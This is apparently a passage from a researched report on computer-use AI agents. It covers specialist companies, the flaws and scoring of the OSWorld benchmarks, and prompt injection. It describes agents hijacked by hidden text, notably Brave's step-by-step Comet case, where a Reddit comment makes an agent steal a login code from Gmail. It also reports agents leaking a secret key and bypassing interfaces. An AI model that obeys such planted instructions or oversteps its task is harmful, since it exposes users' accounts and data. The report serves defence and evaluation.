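Vy used VyUI, a model for finding elements on the screen. The Decoder's *Anthropic acquires Vercept to give Claude sharper eyes* listed VyUI's reported accuracy beside OpenAI's on three grounding tests. VyUI scored 92% against OpenAI's 18.3% on the oldest test, 94.7% against 87.9% on its second version, and 84.8% against 82.3% on a test of web pages. OpenAI's scores on the two versions of the same test are so far apart that they very likely come from different models. Vercept's lead over the stronger one was 2.5 to 6.8 percentage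 points.

On 25 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had acquired Vercept for an undisclosed price. Ehsani, Weihs and Girshick joined Anthropic with their team. Anthropic said that Vercept's work on perception and interaction "maps directly onto" its own hardest problems. It also said that Vercept would wind down its external product, Vy, in the coming weeks, which left Vy's users, unlike Nova Act's, little time to find a replacement.

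Anthropic also reported in the announcement that its Sonnet models had risen from under 15% on OSWorld in late 2024 to 72.5% with Sonnet 4.6. Earlier that month, Simular's paper had reported a best result of 72.6%, using ten attempts and a judge. Anthropic's figure is self-reported and the announcement doesn't give the test conditions, so the two scores may not be strictly comparable. Still, a general model seems to have caught up with an elaborate system built on the previous generation of models.

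Neither company said this was why Vercept sold. A small lead in grounding may have been worth more to a firm that could add it to Claude than to a startup that had to sell a whole product built around it.

### Data, old software and price

H Company offers the best evidence that a specialist can stay ahead of general models. In April 2026 its Holo3 model scored 78.85% on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the OSWorld test, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, according to Journal du Net's *H Company, la pépite française de l'IA*. The company had 75 employees. OpenAI has since moved on to GPT-6 Astra, so the April ranking may no longer hold.

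Cloix gave two reasons for the result. H Company works only on computer use, and he claimed that the American giants' teams in that field are no larger than his. It had also invested heavily in simulated desktop programs for training, while its rivals concentrated on websites, which are easier to copy. Cloix said that people at Anthropic and Google had told him they had no comparable collection. His account is second-hand and comes from a competitor, but the reasoning is sound. Banks and insurers run important desktop programs that few outsiders ever see, and developers cannot train a model on software they don't have. The advantage would last until a larger firm paid for a similar collection.

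Old software also gives specialists customer-specific work. Cloix described business processes of 30 steps in which 28 could go through an API and two could not, because the program is too old or belongs to someone else. An agent that handles those two steps makes the whole process automatic. Simular sought similar customers. Chakra's *Computer Use Agents Part II* (2025), a blog post from a company that sells training data for agents, reported that Simular charged $500 a month per user for an agent aimed at insurance and healthcare firms. The agent ran on the customer's own Mac, kept sensitive information there and came with training on particular claims programs. A large laboratory could do this too, but it has less reason to spend weeks adapting an agent to one insurer's forms.

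Cloix said that a small version of H Company's Holo3 handles 90% of tasks at a hundredth of the cost, and that the agent calls a larger version for the rest. If the large model costs $1 per task, 90 tasks on the small model would cost $0.90 and the other ten would cost $10. The total would be $10.90 rather than $100, so the overall saving is about ninefold, and it depends on the agent recognising which tasks are hard. That is still a large saving, and it would fix a weakness of Surfer 2, whose orchestrator cost between $1 and $5 per complex task because it relied on expensive reasoning models.

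Li makes a different argument about price. In an interview with Leong (2026), in *Simular AI and Computer Use is the Final Frontier in AI*, he said that buyers should compare how many tokens, the pieces of text a model processes, an agent uses per task, rather than the price of each token. He expects an agent to become cheaper every time it repeats a job, following the "power law of practice" that psychologists observe in people. In symbols, the cost of the $n$th repetition would be

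$$C_n = C_1 n^{-b}$$

With $b = 0.3$, a value chosen only for illustration, the hundredth run would cost a quarter as much as the first. This is a prediction about what agents should do. The saving has a limit, since the cheapest way to repeat a job is to replay fixed steps, as RPA does. An agent that saves money by checking the screen less often will also be slower to notice that a page has changed.

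H Company and Simular share the weakness of depending on other firms' models. Surfer 2 needed Claude and o3, and Agent S3 needed GPT-5 and Claude for its best results. Even some of H Company's own models start from another firm's. LeMagIT's *H Company lance un modèle pour automatiser les logiciels métiers* reported in March 2026 that the company had made Holotron-12B by further training an open model from Nvidia. Using an open model protects a startup from a supplier that raises its prices or withdraws access, but anyone else can start from the same model.

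Dependence also helps specialists, because an agent built on Claude usually improves when Anthropic improves Claude. The specialist only has to add enough to the general model to justify its fee. In April 2025, Simular's agent design added 8.5 percentage points to Claude's score. If such designs add only one or two points to later models, customers will pay for the desktop data and the help with old software, and much less for the agent's design.

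Customers' results would be better evidence than test scores for comparing specialist and general agents, but so far those results come from the sellers. H Company told LeMagIT that its agents could cut errors in invoice processing by 30% and speed it up by 40%. Without the original error rate, a firm can't tell how many wrong invoices would remain. Cloix also said that an agent at a hospital in Bangalore had halved waiting times in the emergency department by taking over data entry from nurses, who still approved each record. That would be a large benefit, and an independent study could check it fairly easily.

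In the second half of 2026, H Company was selling agents mainly to large, long-established firms and offering a free Chrome extension. In the extension's supervised mode, the user confirms every action. In its autonomous mode, according to Journal du Net's *HoloTab*, the agent stops only at login forms and before online payments, so it could send an email without the user's approval. Simular was promoting Sai, an always-on agent that operates the user's computer and machines in the cloud. Li was looking for partners among South Korea's hardware makers. The Vercept founders who joined Anthropic were working on Claude.

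## How OSWorld measures the gap between agents and people

The desktop scores that H Company, Simular and Anthropic quoted come from OSWorld, a test in which agents carry out tasks on a virtual computer and a program checks the results. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) published 369 tasks for Ubuntu, a version of Linux, in *OSWorld* and tested both AI models and people on them. Their group, XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong, corrected the set in July 2025 and named the new version OSWorld-Verified. In June 2026 it released OSWorld 2.0, a separate set of much longer tasks. Many people still call the corrected version OSWorld, so scores with the same label can come from different tasks.

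### One task from start to check

In one task, the cells of a spreadsheet are so big that the user can't click the right one, and the user tells the agent to "zoom out a little bit". An attempt goes roughly like this:

1. A configuration file specifies a saved state of a virtual machine, which is a computer simulated in software. The test program restores that state, copies the spreadsheet onto the machine and opens it at 260% zoom.
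2. The agent receives the request and a screenshot of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. Testers can also give it the accessibility tree, a program's own list of its controls.
3. The agent writes a line of Python code that operates the mouse or keyboard, for example to hold Ctrl and scroll. The test program runs the code and returns a new screenshot.
4. When the agent considers the job finished, it outputs DONE. If it considers the job impossible, it outputs FAIL.
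5. The test program retrieves the zoom level and compares it with the original. A lower level earns 1 point, and anything else earns 0.

The last step accepts any zoom level below 260%. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that an agent could click the wrong part of the zoom bar, shrink the sheet to an impractical 10%, and still pass.

Many checks are more exact. If the task is to edit a spreadsheet, the program can compare the saved file with a correct copy. Xie and colleagues wrote 134 checking functions, and nine students spent about 1,800 hours preparing the tasks.

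The program checks only the final state, so an agent can take any route to it. As in REAL, though, the check can miss damage done along the way, such as a deleted file. Xie and colleagues acknowledged that they had found no efficient way to detect such side effects.

### Beginners as the human baseline

Xie and colleagues measured human performance by having computer science students attempt every task. The students had basic computer skills but had not seen the tasks or the software before. They completed 72.36% of the tasks (267 of 369), with a median time of 112 seconds per task. On 100 tasks from WebArena, the same procedure gave a completion rate of 88% and a median time of 35 seconds.

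The 72% figure therefore describes capable beginners. A bookkeeper who uses spreadsheets every day would probably do better on the spreadsheet tasks. Epoch AI assumes that the students' failures came partly from vague instructions, faulty tasks and a lack of motivation. XLANG Lab kept the figure as its human baseline after correcting the tasks, although the corrections might have raised people's scores too.

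The best agent in the 2024 paper completed 12.24% of the tasks, a result that is now outdated. It used GPT-4 with the accessibility tree as input and no screenshots. With screenshots alone, no model exceeded 5.8%. On tasks that involved several applications, people completed 73% and no agent reached 8%.

Thirty of the 369 tasks are designed to be impossible, and the correct response to them is FAIL. One of these asks for Korean menus in Chrome, which Surfer 2 found a way to produce. An agent that output FAIL on every task would have scored 8.1%, higher than 21 of the 26 combinations of model and input that Xie and colleagues tested.

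### From 12% to 90%

XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes the problems in OSWorld that were raised in about 300 reports over its first 15 months. Some websites had changed their pages or started blocking automated visitors. Speedtest.net had removed the export function that one task relied on. Some checks rejected correct work. For example, one task was to double-space the first two paragraphs of a document. A user might or might not want double spacing on the empty line between them, but the check accepted only one answer.

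About ten people spent roughly two months on the repairs. The lab says it mostly changed the checks and adjusted the instructions only where necessary, while Epoch AI found that the July 2025 release updated most of the instructions. Either way, scores from before July 2025 are not directly comparable with later ones.

| Date | Version | Agent | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Original | GPT-4 | 12.2% |
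| July 2025 | Verified | Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.9% |
| July 2025 | Verified | CoACT-1, an agent system | 60.8% |
| By June 2026 | Verified | Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.5% |
| August 2026 | Verified | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% |
| August 2026 | Verified | Intelligence-Indeed Agent | 90.2% |

XLANG Lab ran the two July 2025 tests itself. Yutori, a company that sells AI agents, lists the August 2026 scores in *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official table that it maintains.

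Anthropic reported that its Sonnet models' scores rose from under 15% in late 2024 to 72.5% in February 2026. These corrections were made during that period, so they may account for a small part of the rise. Most of it must reflect real improvement in the models, because fixing a few hundred problems could not raise scores that much.

The table also gives some evidence of how much a specialist can add to a general model. In July 2025, the best agent system was 17 percentage points ahead of the best general model. A year later, the best system led Claude Fable 5 by only about four points.

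Both August 2026 scores are well above the students' 72%. Agents therefore beat newcomers at short tasks in free office software, but the students' score is little help in judging how an agent compares with an experienced employee.

### What Epoch AI found in the tasks

Epoch AI examined the corrected set when the best scores were close to 70%. One researcher classified all 361 tasks in general use, which leave out eight that need Google Drive. A second reviewed a random sample, and the published shares take into account how often the two agreed.

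| Finding | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| An agent can do the task in a terminal alone | About 15% |
| Typed commands or scripts can replace much of the screen work | A further 30% |
| The task depends on live websites | About 10% |
| The task contains a serious error | About 10% |
| The instructions changed again after July 2025 | About 10% |

Nearly half of OSWorld's tasks need little or no clicking. For example, to fill every blank cell in a spreadsheet with the value above it, an agent can write a short Python script that edits the file. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 download a spreadsheet package for this kind of work, even though it had no separate tool for running code.

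How much this matters depends on what the score is for. A user who wants the blank cells filled has no reason to object to a script. But an insurer whose old claims program works only through its graphical interface needs an agent that can click accurately, and a high OSWorld score is weaker evidence of that than it appears.

The errors make top scores harder to interpret. In one task, the stored answer to a calculation is 24.93, but Epoch AI calculates 25.27, so an agent that gets the calculation right fails. In another, the user wants a rental car from the 10th to the 11th of the month, but the check also requires pick-up and return at noon, which the user never mentioned. If about a tenth of the tasks still have such errors, an agent that did everything right would score near 90%, as the best system now does. Differences of a few points between top systems could come from how they handle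 faulty tasks.

Ambiguous tasks are harder to count. The two Epoch AI researchers disagreed about whether an instruction to align a text box on a slide clearly referred to the text or to the box. An agent with perfect control of the software could guess wrong and fail, while a human assistant facing the same instruction could ask what it meant.

Epoch AI found OSWorld's tasks representative of ordinary computer work and its error rate normal for AI tests. It also accepted that much of the rise in scores reflected better computer use. XLANG Lab had already conceded in 2025 that "providing reliable rewards consumes more human resources than we imagined". In its next set of tasks, the lab addressed several of the criticisms by replacing live websites with its own copies and auditing the checks for both false passes and false failures.

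### Agents on live websites

Copied websites make scores comparable, but customers will use these agents on live sites. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested agents on Online-Mind2Web, their set of 300 tasks across 136 live websites, and had people judge the results. OpenAI's Operator completed about 61% of the tasks. Several other agents completed only about 30%, including Browser Use, whose developers had reported close to 90% on WebVoyager. Surfer 2 later scored 97.1% on WebVoyager.

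The researchers attributed much of the difference to WebVoyager's easy tasks, about half of which a simple agent could complete by searching Google. A lower score on harder tasks doesn't show that the developers' earlier score was wrong. The agents date from early 2025, so their results are a poor guide to current ones. The study is still a good reason to ask which websites and tasks a high score is based on.

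### Longer tasks in OSWorld 2.0

By mid-2026 OSWorld-Verified was too easy to show how much agents still had to improve. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by Mengqi Yuan and colleagues at XLANG Lab, made the gap between agents and people measurable again with 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, 48 times as long as the original ones. Claude Opus 4.7 needed an average of 318 steps per task, compared with about 30 for agents on the old set.

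In one task, an employee wants to claim travel expenses. The agent has to find the right account codes in the company's guidelines, collect receipts from email, match them with charges on a bank's website, and get the employee's details from an earlier report. While it works, a new email arrives that changes the claim. The documents also contain an inconsistency that only the employee can resolve. A language model plays the employee and answers if the agent asks.

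Claude Opus 4.7 kept much of the evidence through this task, but by the time it submitted the claim it had lost exact details of the daily allowance and the attachments. This failure was typical. The agents could click and write code well enough, but they lost track of instructions, missed new messages, guessed when they should have asked and submitted work without checking it. They spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from or repairing mistakes.

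At release, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks, and GPT-5.5 completed 13.0%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, but none of those that take more than 163 minutes.

Factors other than length also made tasks difficult for the agents. Only 11% of the tasks that take a person under half an hour were also easy for the agents, although the set contains few tasks that short. For example, in a hotel booking task, an advertisement moves around the screen. A person can follow it with the pointer and close it, but an agent that works from screenshots clicks where the advertisement was a few seconds earlier.

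The researchers also looked for side effects that the original checks missed. One agent published a project to GitLab, a site for sharing code, with a secret access key in one of the files. Across 216 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the agents bypassed the visible interface in about a third of the tasks. That might be harmless when an agent edits a spreadsheet file directly, but extracting hidden data from a website is more serious.

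OSWorld 2.0 has no human success rate comparable to the students' 72%. To confirm that each task was possible, two people who had not designed it completed it. Agents are therefore compared with a trained person who finishes the work, a standard that is more demanding than a beginner's first attempt and closer to what an employer expects.

### Why 72.6% and 20.6% are not comparable

OpenAI reported a score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0. That score and the 20.6% from June measure different things, so they don't show that completion more than tripled in three months.

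Each task has an average of about 27 checkpoints, such as the right account code or the right receipt. As Epoch AI explains, the strict score counts only tasks in which every checkpoint passes, and the partial score is the average share of checkpoints passed. If $s_i$ is the share of the credit that an agent earns on task $i$, then over $N$ tasks

$$\text{partial} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i s_i, \qquad \text{strict} = \frac{\text{number of tasks with } s_i = 1}{N}$$

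If an agent files the travel claim with 24 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints correct, but enters the wrong account code and leaves out two receipts, it scores 89% with partial credit and zero under strict scoring. The finance department will probably send the claim back to the employee.

An agent with a partial score of 72.6% could have a strict score of zero, if it got 72.6% of the checkpoints right on every task, or of 72.6%, if it finished that share of the tasks perfectly and did nothing on the rest. The two scores can also rank agents differently. In June, GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Claude Opus 4.7 (49.5% against 48.9%) but completed fewer tasks (13.0% against 18.2%).

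Astra's 72.6% is a partial score, so the comparable June result is Claude Opus 4.8's 54.8%. The comparison is still loose because, according to Steel.dev, which tracks such results, OpenAI ran Astra on a later release of the tasks and only on those that work offline.

Other agents have since been tested under more familiar conditions. The first four rows below come from the public leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page, as of late November 2026. Snorkel AI, a data company, helped build the test. The other rows are the developers' own figures, as listed by Steel.dev.

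| Agent | Strict | Partial |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% | 77.7% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.3% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% |
| Simular Sai | 28.3% | 73.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 72.6% |

Simular's Sai has almost the same partial score as Astra and completed 28% of the tasks. Judging by the other agents, Astra's strict score is probably between 25% and 45%, though even that range is uncertain because the task subsets differ.

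The best strict score has more than doubled since June, but the leaderboard scores are rough estimates. Claude Opus 5 is listed twice at its highest effort setting, with strict scores of 44.3% and 31.4% and no explanation for the difference. With only 108 tasks, a score near 44% also has a margin of error of about nine points either way, so Claude Opus 5's lead over Muse Spark 1.3 could be due to chance.

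Developers also change the test. Anthropic modified some tasks and the grading for Claude Fable 5.1. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) gives its agent a separate tool for typing system commands, and uses the same model to run the agent, play the user and grade the parts of the work that need judgement. Such changes may be sensible, but because of them, a two-point lead in one company's announcement is weak evidence of which agent is better.

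### One success and repeated success

Most of these scores are success rates on a single attempt and leave reliability unmeasured. If an agent succeeds in $c$ of $n$ runs of a task and a tester picks $k$ of those runs at random, the chance that all $k$ succeeded is

$$\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ runs from $n$. With five runs there are ten ways to choose three. If four of the five succeeded, four of those ten choices contain only successes, so the chance is 40%.

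Here is an invented example with four tasks, five runs each and $k = 3$:

| Task | Successful runs | One attempt | At least one of three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom out | 5 of 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fill blank cells | 4 of 5 | 80% | 100% | 40% |
| Export a table | 3 of 5 | 60% | 100% | 10% |
| Align a text box | 0 of 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | | 60% | 75% | 37.5% |

The same 20 runs give a score of 75%, 60% or 37.5%, depending on the measure. H Company used the most lenient kind of measure when it claimed that Surfer 2 exceeded human performance. The strictest measure is the most relevant to an agent that enters invoices unsupervised.

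In Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues' 2026 reliability study, the GPT-5 agent solved more than twice as many OSWorld tasks in at least one of ten runs as it did in all ten. That agent is no longer among the best, and stronger models may be more consistent, but the leaderboards seldom show whether they are. For example, the entry for Claude Fable 5 that Yutori reproduces is based on a single run, so its listed standard deviation of 0.0 is not evidence of consistency.

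An agent that scores 86% in each of three rounds could complete anywhere from 58% to 86% of the tasks in all three. The share would be 86% if it failed the same tasks each time. It would be 58% if it failed a different 14% each time, because 42% of the tasks would then fail once. For Claude Opus 5's 44% on OSWorld 2.0, the same calculation gives a range of 0 to 44%, so a firm can't tell from the score alone whether there is even one long task it could safely hand over.

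### Time and cost compared with a person

Agents were slow on the original short tasks. Simular's Agent S3 with GPT-5 averaged about 15 minutes per task, while the students' median was under two minutes. The comparison is rough, because it sets an average against a median and the students sometimes failed, but the agent was clearly slower.

Agents may now be faster than people on long tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gives average times of about 40 minutes per task for Astra, which scored 72.6%, and about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 65.7%. The median task in the full set takes a skilled person about 96 minutes. OpenAI's times are based on simulated delays and cover only some of the tasks, and the agent often fails to finish work that the person completes. Still, a user can do something else while the agent runs, so for many jobs speed is no longer the main obstacle.

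Cost depends heavily on how many tasks the agent finishes. Dividing the average cost of an attempt by the strict success rate gives the cost of one completed task:

| Agent | Cost per attempt | Strict score | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $72.40 | 20.6% | $351 |
| GPT-5.5 | $25.50 | 13.0% | $196 |
| Simular Sai | $15.70 | 28.3% | $56 |
| MiniMax M3 | $2.40 | 4.6% | $52 |

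At an illustrative rate of $40 an hour, 1.6 hours of a person's time costs $64. At that rate, Sai and MiniMax M3, a cheap model from China, already cost slightly less than a person. But MiniMax M3 completes fewer than one task in 20, and those are probably among the easiest.

The table also leaves out the cost of checking which attempts succeeded. Sai makes about 3.5 attempts for every task it completes. If a person spends ten minutes checking each attempt, that adds about $24 per completed task and brings the total to roughly $79. MiniMax M3 makes nearly 22 attempts per completed task, so its total rises to about $197.

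This calculation is too harsh on agents in one respect, because it treats unfinished work as worthless. An expense claim with 24 of 27 details correct could save an employee an hour if the three errors were easy to find, but much of that time would be lost if the employee had to recheck every receipt.

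## Hidden instructions in web pages and the Comet browser

OSWorld measures how often agents fail when nobody is trying to mislead them. On the open web, agents also read text written by strangers, some of whom may want to take control of them. In August 2025 the browser company Brave published a demonstration in which a user asked Comet, an AI browser from the startup Perplexity, to summarize a Reddit page, and one comment on the page made Comet give away access to the user's account.

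### One stream of text

The formula for the agent's cycle lists the user's goal $g$ and the observation $o_t$ separately, but the program around the model joins them into one sequence of tokens. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) calls this mixing of trusted and untrusted text the "original sin" that makes language models vulnerable.

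Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize a forum page, and one of the page's 300 comments is worded as an instruction to the agent. A developer can label the page's text as untrusted, but the labels go into the same stream of text as the page itself. The model's training may lead it to respect them, though nothing outside the model forces it to.

An agent has to follow some of the legitimate instructions that fill websites. It could not fill in a form, for example, if it ignored directions such as "enter the date as day, month, year". It therefore has to judge which instructions serve the user's request, and an attacker can write text that makes a harmful step look necessary.

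Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a field on a website and the site's database runs it. Programmers can prevent that by sending the command and the user's data to the database separately. Language models have no equivalent separate input for data, and Willison wrote in 2025 that nobody knew a reliable way to make a model follow instructions in one kind of text while treating another kind only as data.

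### What a login adds

An agent that follows a hidden instruction can use any account the user is logged in to. Browsers normally enforce the same-origin policy, which stops code from one site from reading a user's data on another, so a malicious page can't read an open Gmail tab. An agent gets around this protection because it acts for the user, who is allowed to open both sites. In *Agentic Browser Security*, their account of the Comet case written for Brave, Chaikin and Kaul Sahib call such protections "effectively useless" once an agent follows instructions from a page.

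"Lethal trifecta" is Willison's name for the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. An agent needs all three to leak a secret, but it can do damage without outside communication. eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot* describes an Anthropic test in which Claude emptied an inbox after receiving a fake email with instructions to delete all messages "for security reasons".

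### The Comet demonstration

Brave was building its own browsing agent, Leo, and examined Comet for comparison. The demonstration went as follows:

1. The attacker posts a Reddit comment with instructions behind a spoiler tag, which hides text until a reader clicks on it.
2. The user opens the page in Comet and presses the button that summarises it.
3. Comet sends part of the page to its model, including the hidden comment, without distinguishing it from the user's request.
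4. The agent opens the user's Perplexity account page, reads the email address there and starts a login, which makes Perplexity email a one-time code.
5. The agent opens Gmail, where the user is already logged in, and reads the code.
6. The agent posts the email address and the code as a reply to the Reddit comment.

The attacker can now take over the Perplexity account, and the user did nothing after step 2. A one-time code is supposed to prove that the person logging in can read the owner's email, but the agent could read that email too. Brave staged this attack itself and reported no real victims. The agent would have had the same access to a bank or an employer's system if the user had been logged in there.

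Brave reported the problem to Perplexity on 25 July 2025. Perplexity acknowledged it and made a first fix within two days, but Brave retested on 28 July and found the fix incomplete. On 13 August the problem appeared to be solved, and Brave published its account a week later. Tests after publication showed that Perplexity still hadn't fully stopped this kind of attack, so Brave reported it again. This timeline comes from Brave, a competitor, though Brave credits Perplexity with a quick first response.

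The repeated fixes also show how hard it is to confirm that such a flaw is gone. A tester can check the fix for an ordinary software bug by repeating the steps that caused it, but even if one hidden comment stops working, another with different wording may still succeed.

Chaikin and Kaul Sahib of Brave then reported further weaknesses in Comet and other AI browsers in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, and called prompt injection "a systemic challenge" for the whole category. As the title suggests, an agent that reads screenshots can also pick up instructions that a person would not notice. Willison (2025) could not tell from Brave's report whether the companies had fixed these newer flaws. OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025, the same month as Brave's report, and Fortune (2025) reported that researchers soon manipulated its agent with a few words hidden in a Google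 Doc. Amazon has also sued over Comet, but the lawsuit concerns permission to use a website rather than hidden text.

### How often attacks succeed

Demonstrations show only that an attack is possible. To measure how often attacks work, *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) connected OSWorld's virtual desktop to copies of three web services: a forum, a chat service and a file-sharing site. The user asks the agent for something ordinary, such as installing a program by following advice on the forum. The attacker can write only where any user could, for example in a comment, and tries to make the agent delete a system file, stop a service or send out private files.

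The researchers combined nine ordinary tasks with 24 harmful goals and four variations in wording, which gave 864 tests. In the main experiment, the agent started on the page that contained the attack. They ran each test three times and counted the attack as successful if it worked at least once. A language model separately judged whether the agent tried to carry out the harmful goal.

| Agent | Tried the harmful goal | Completed it |
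|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 66.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer-use version | 64.4% | 42.9% |
| OpenAI's Operator, user approves everything | 47.8% | 30.9% |
| Operator, user stops attacks when asked | 14.1% | 7.6% |

Operator's low figure therefore depends on an attentive user who refuses at the right moment.

These agents are now old, but a further experiment suggests that more capable ones may also be vulnerable. Liao and colleagues took 50 of the most successful attacks and had the agents start each task from the beginning, so they had to find the page first. The attacks succeeded 50% of the time against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 83% against Claude Opus 4.5 and 50% against Claude Opus 4.6. A typical attack would succeed less often, because the researchers chose these 50 for their success.

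Claude 3.7 Sonnet avoided 25 of the attacks, but in 22 of those cases it had failed to reach the page or to complete the harmful task. Opus 4.6 reached the page every time, recognised 25 of the attacks and carried out the other 25. As agents become better at using computers, fewer attacks will fail by accident, so agents have to get better at recognising attacks just to stay equally safe.

### Anthropic's tests in the browser

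Anthropic has published the most detailed figures for a commercial browser agent. Before piloting its Chrome extension in August 2025, the company ran 123 test cases from 29 attack scenarios. The attacks succeeded in 23.6% of cases without safeguards and 11.2% with them. Willison (2025) called the lower figure "still a catastrophic failure rate".

A year later the test had become too easy. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, no attack in it succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Fable 5, even without additional safeguards. The company retired it and had professional attackers write stronger attacks. The new rates count only attacks that the model actually encountered:

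| Model and safeguards | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, none | 17.6% |
| Opus 4.5, the best available in November 2025 | 16.7% |
| Opus 5, none | 3.8% |
| Opus 5, current | 0% |
| Fable 5, current | 0.3% |

The November 2025 safeguards made almost no difference against these newer attacks. Today's safeguards could become just as ineffective when attackers change their methods, and Anthropic calls prompt injection "a moving target". The company says the few successful attacks on Fable 5 were all in low-severity scenarios, but the announcement does not include the number of attacks used to calculate the percentages.

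The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* cites the July 2026 system card for Opus 5, the technical report that accompanied the model. The card reports that no attack succeeded across 129 browser scenarios. If each scenario were a single independent attack, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level.

The choice of attacks matters even more. For the previous model, Opus 4.8, the blog post *Anthropic Published a 31.5% Hijack Rate* cites an attack success rate of 31.5% without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The attacker adapted to the model, and the test used 129 web environments that Anthropic had kept out of training. On another internal test, which combined attack techniques already known to work, Anthropic reported a rate below 0.08% for the same model with its safeguards.

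The Opus 5 card compares models from different companies on a general prompt-injection test by the security firm Gray Swan. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*). Anthropic chose to publish these figures, in which its own model did best, but the test belongs to an outside firm.

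### When attempts are cheap

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$P_k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

With $p = 1\%$, a hundred attempts give the attacker a 63% chance. Real attempts are not fully independent, as the published measurements show:

| Model | One attempt | More attempts, measured | If independent |
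|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a screen | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | almost 100% |

The figures for Opus 4.5, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and for GPT-5.6 Sol come from Gray Swan's tests. VentureBeat took the Opus 4.6 figures from Anthropic's system card. The gap between the last two columns suggests that a model resists some attacks almost every time and others hardly at all. Repeated attempts still help the attacker a great deal. With safeguards on, 57.1% of the attacks on Opus 4.6 had succeeded by the 200th attempt. The setting also matters, since none of 200 attempts against the same model succeeded in a restricted coding environment.

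An attacker can privately test hundreds of versions of a hidden instruction on their own copy of the browser, then post only the wording that worked.

One comment can also reach many agents. Suppose 50,000 people ask their agents to summarise a popular page, and a hidden instruction succeeds 0.3% of the time. The attacker would get into 150 accounts on average with a single comment. This average holds even if the attempts are not independent.

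For ordinary mistakes, a 0.3% error rate would be excellent. A firm with 200 invoices a month would average less than one wrong invoice a month, and the error would probably be harmless. But an attacker looks for the inputs that fail and decides what happens when they do, which is why Willison says that in application security "99% is a failing grade".

### Training the model to resist

AI companies start by training the model to recognise injected instructions and keep to the user's request. Anthropic keeps a library of attacks from automated attackers, outside testers and real use, and adds every new attack that succeeds against a current model. Training probably explains most of the drop from 17.6% for Opus 4.5 to 3.8% for Opus 5, since neither figure includes additional safeguards.

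*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a model OpenAI built to find attacks on the Atlas agent. The attacking model proposes hidden text, and a simulator runs the agent as if it had read that text. The attacker receives a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, revises the text and tries again several times. OpenAI trains the attacker by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for attacks that work, and then trains the Atlas agent on the attacks it currently fails to resist.

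In one example, OpenAI's automated attacker placed an email in the user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and instead sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter. OpenAI says the automated attacker has found strategies that its human testers missed, but Anthropic wrote that human experts consistently beat automated systems at finding creative attacks. Together, these accounts are a good reason to use both human and automated testers.

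Training is limited because the model learns from attacks that are already known, and because its resistance remains a learned tendency rather than a rule that software enforces. Liao and colleagues tested their 50 most successful attacks on Meta SecAlign, an open model trained specifically to put trusted instructions ahead of untrusted data. The model still followed the malicious instructions in about half of the attacks.

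### Checking what the agent reads and does

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories, in this case safe or suspicious. Anthropic uses classifiers at two points. Before Claude acts on a page or an email, "probes" scan the content for likely attacks and warn Claude if they find one. Before Claude clicks or types, another classifier compares the planned action with the user's original request and blocks the action if the two don't match.

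Scanning content for attacks is difficult because they can take endless forms. Liao and colleagues tested two scanners, LlamaFirewall and PromptArmor, and the best version detected only 30% of the attacks.

Checking the agent's actions avoids part of this problem because the classifier doesn't have to recognise the hidden text. Summarising a Reddit page doesn't obviously require a one-time code from Gmail, so this check could have stopped the Comet attack however the comment was worded. The check is weaker when the harmful action resembles the requested one. For example, if a user asks the agent to pay an invoice and an attacker has changed the account number, the check may miss the change because the user did ask for a payment.

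Anthropic trusts these checks enough to let Claude in Chrome act without asking for approval at each step, although users can turn manual approval back on. Brave's researchers had recommended that agents always ask before sensitive actions such as sending an email, but this safeguard works only if people read what they approve.

### Restricting sites and accounts

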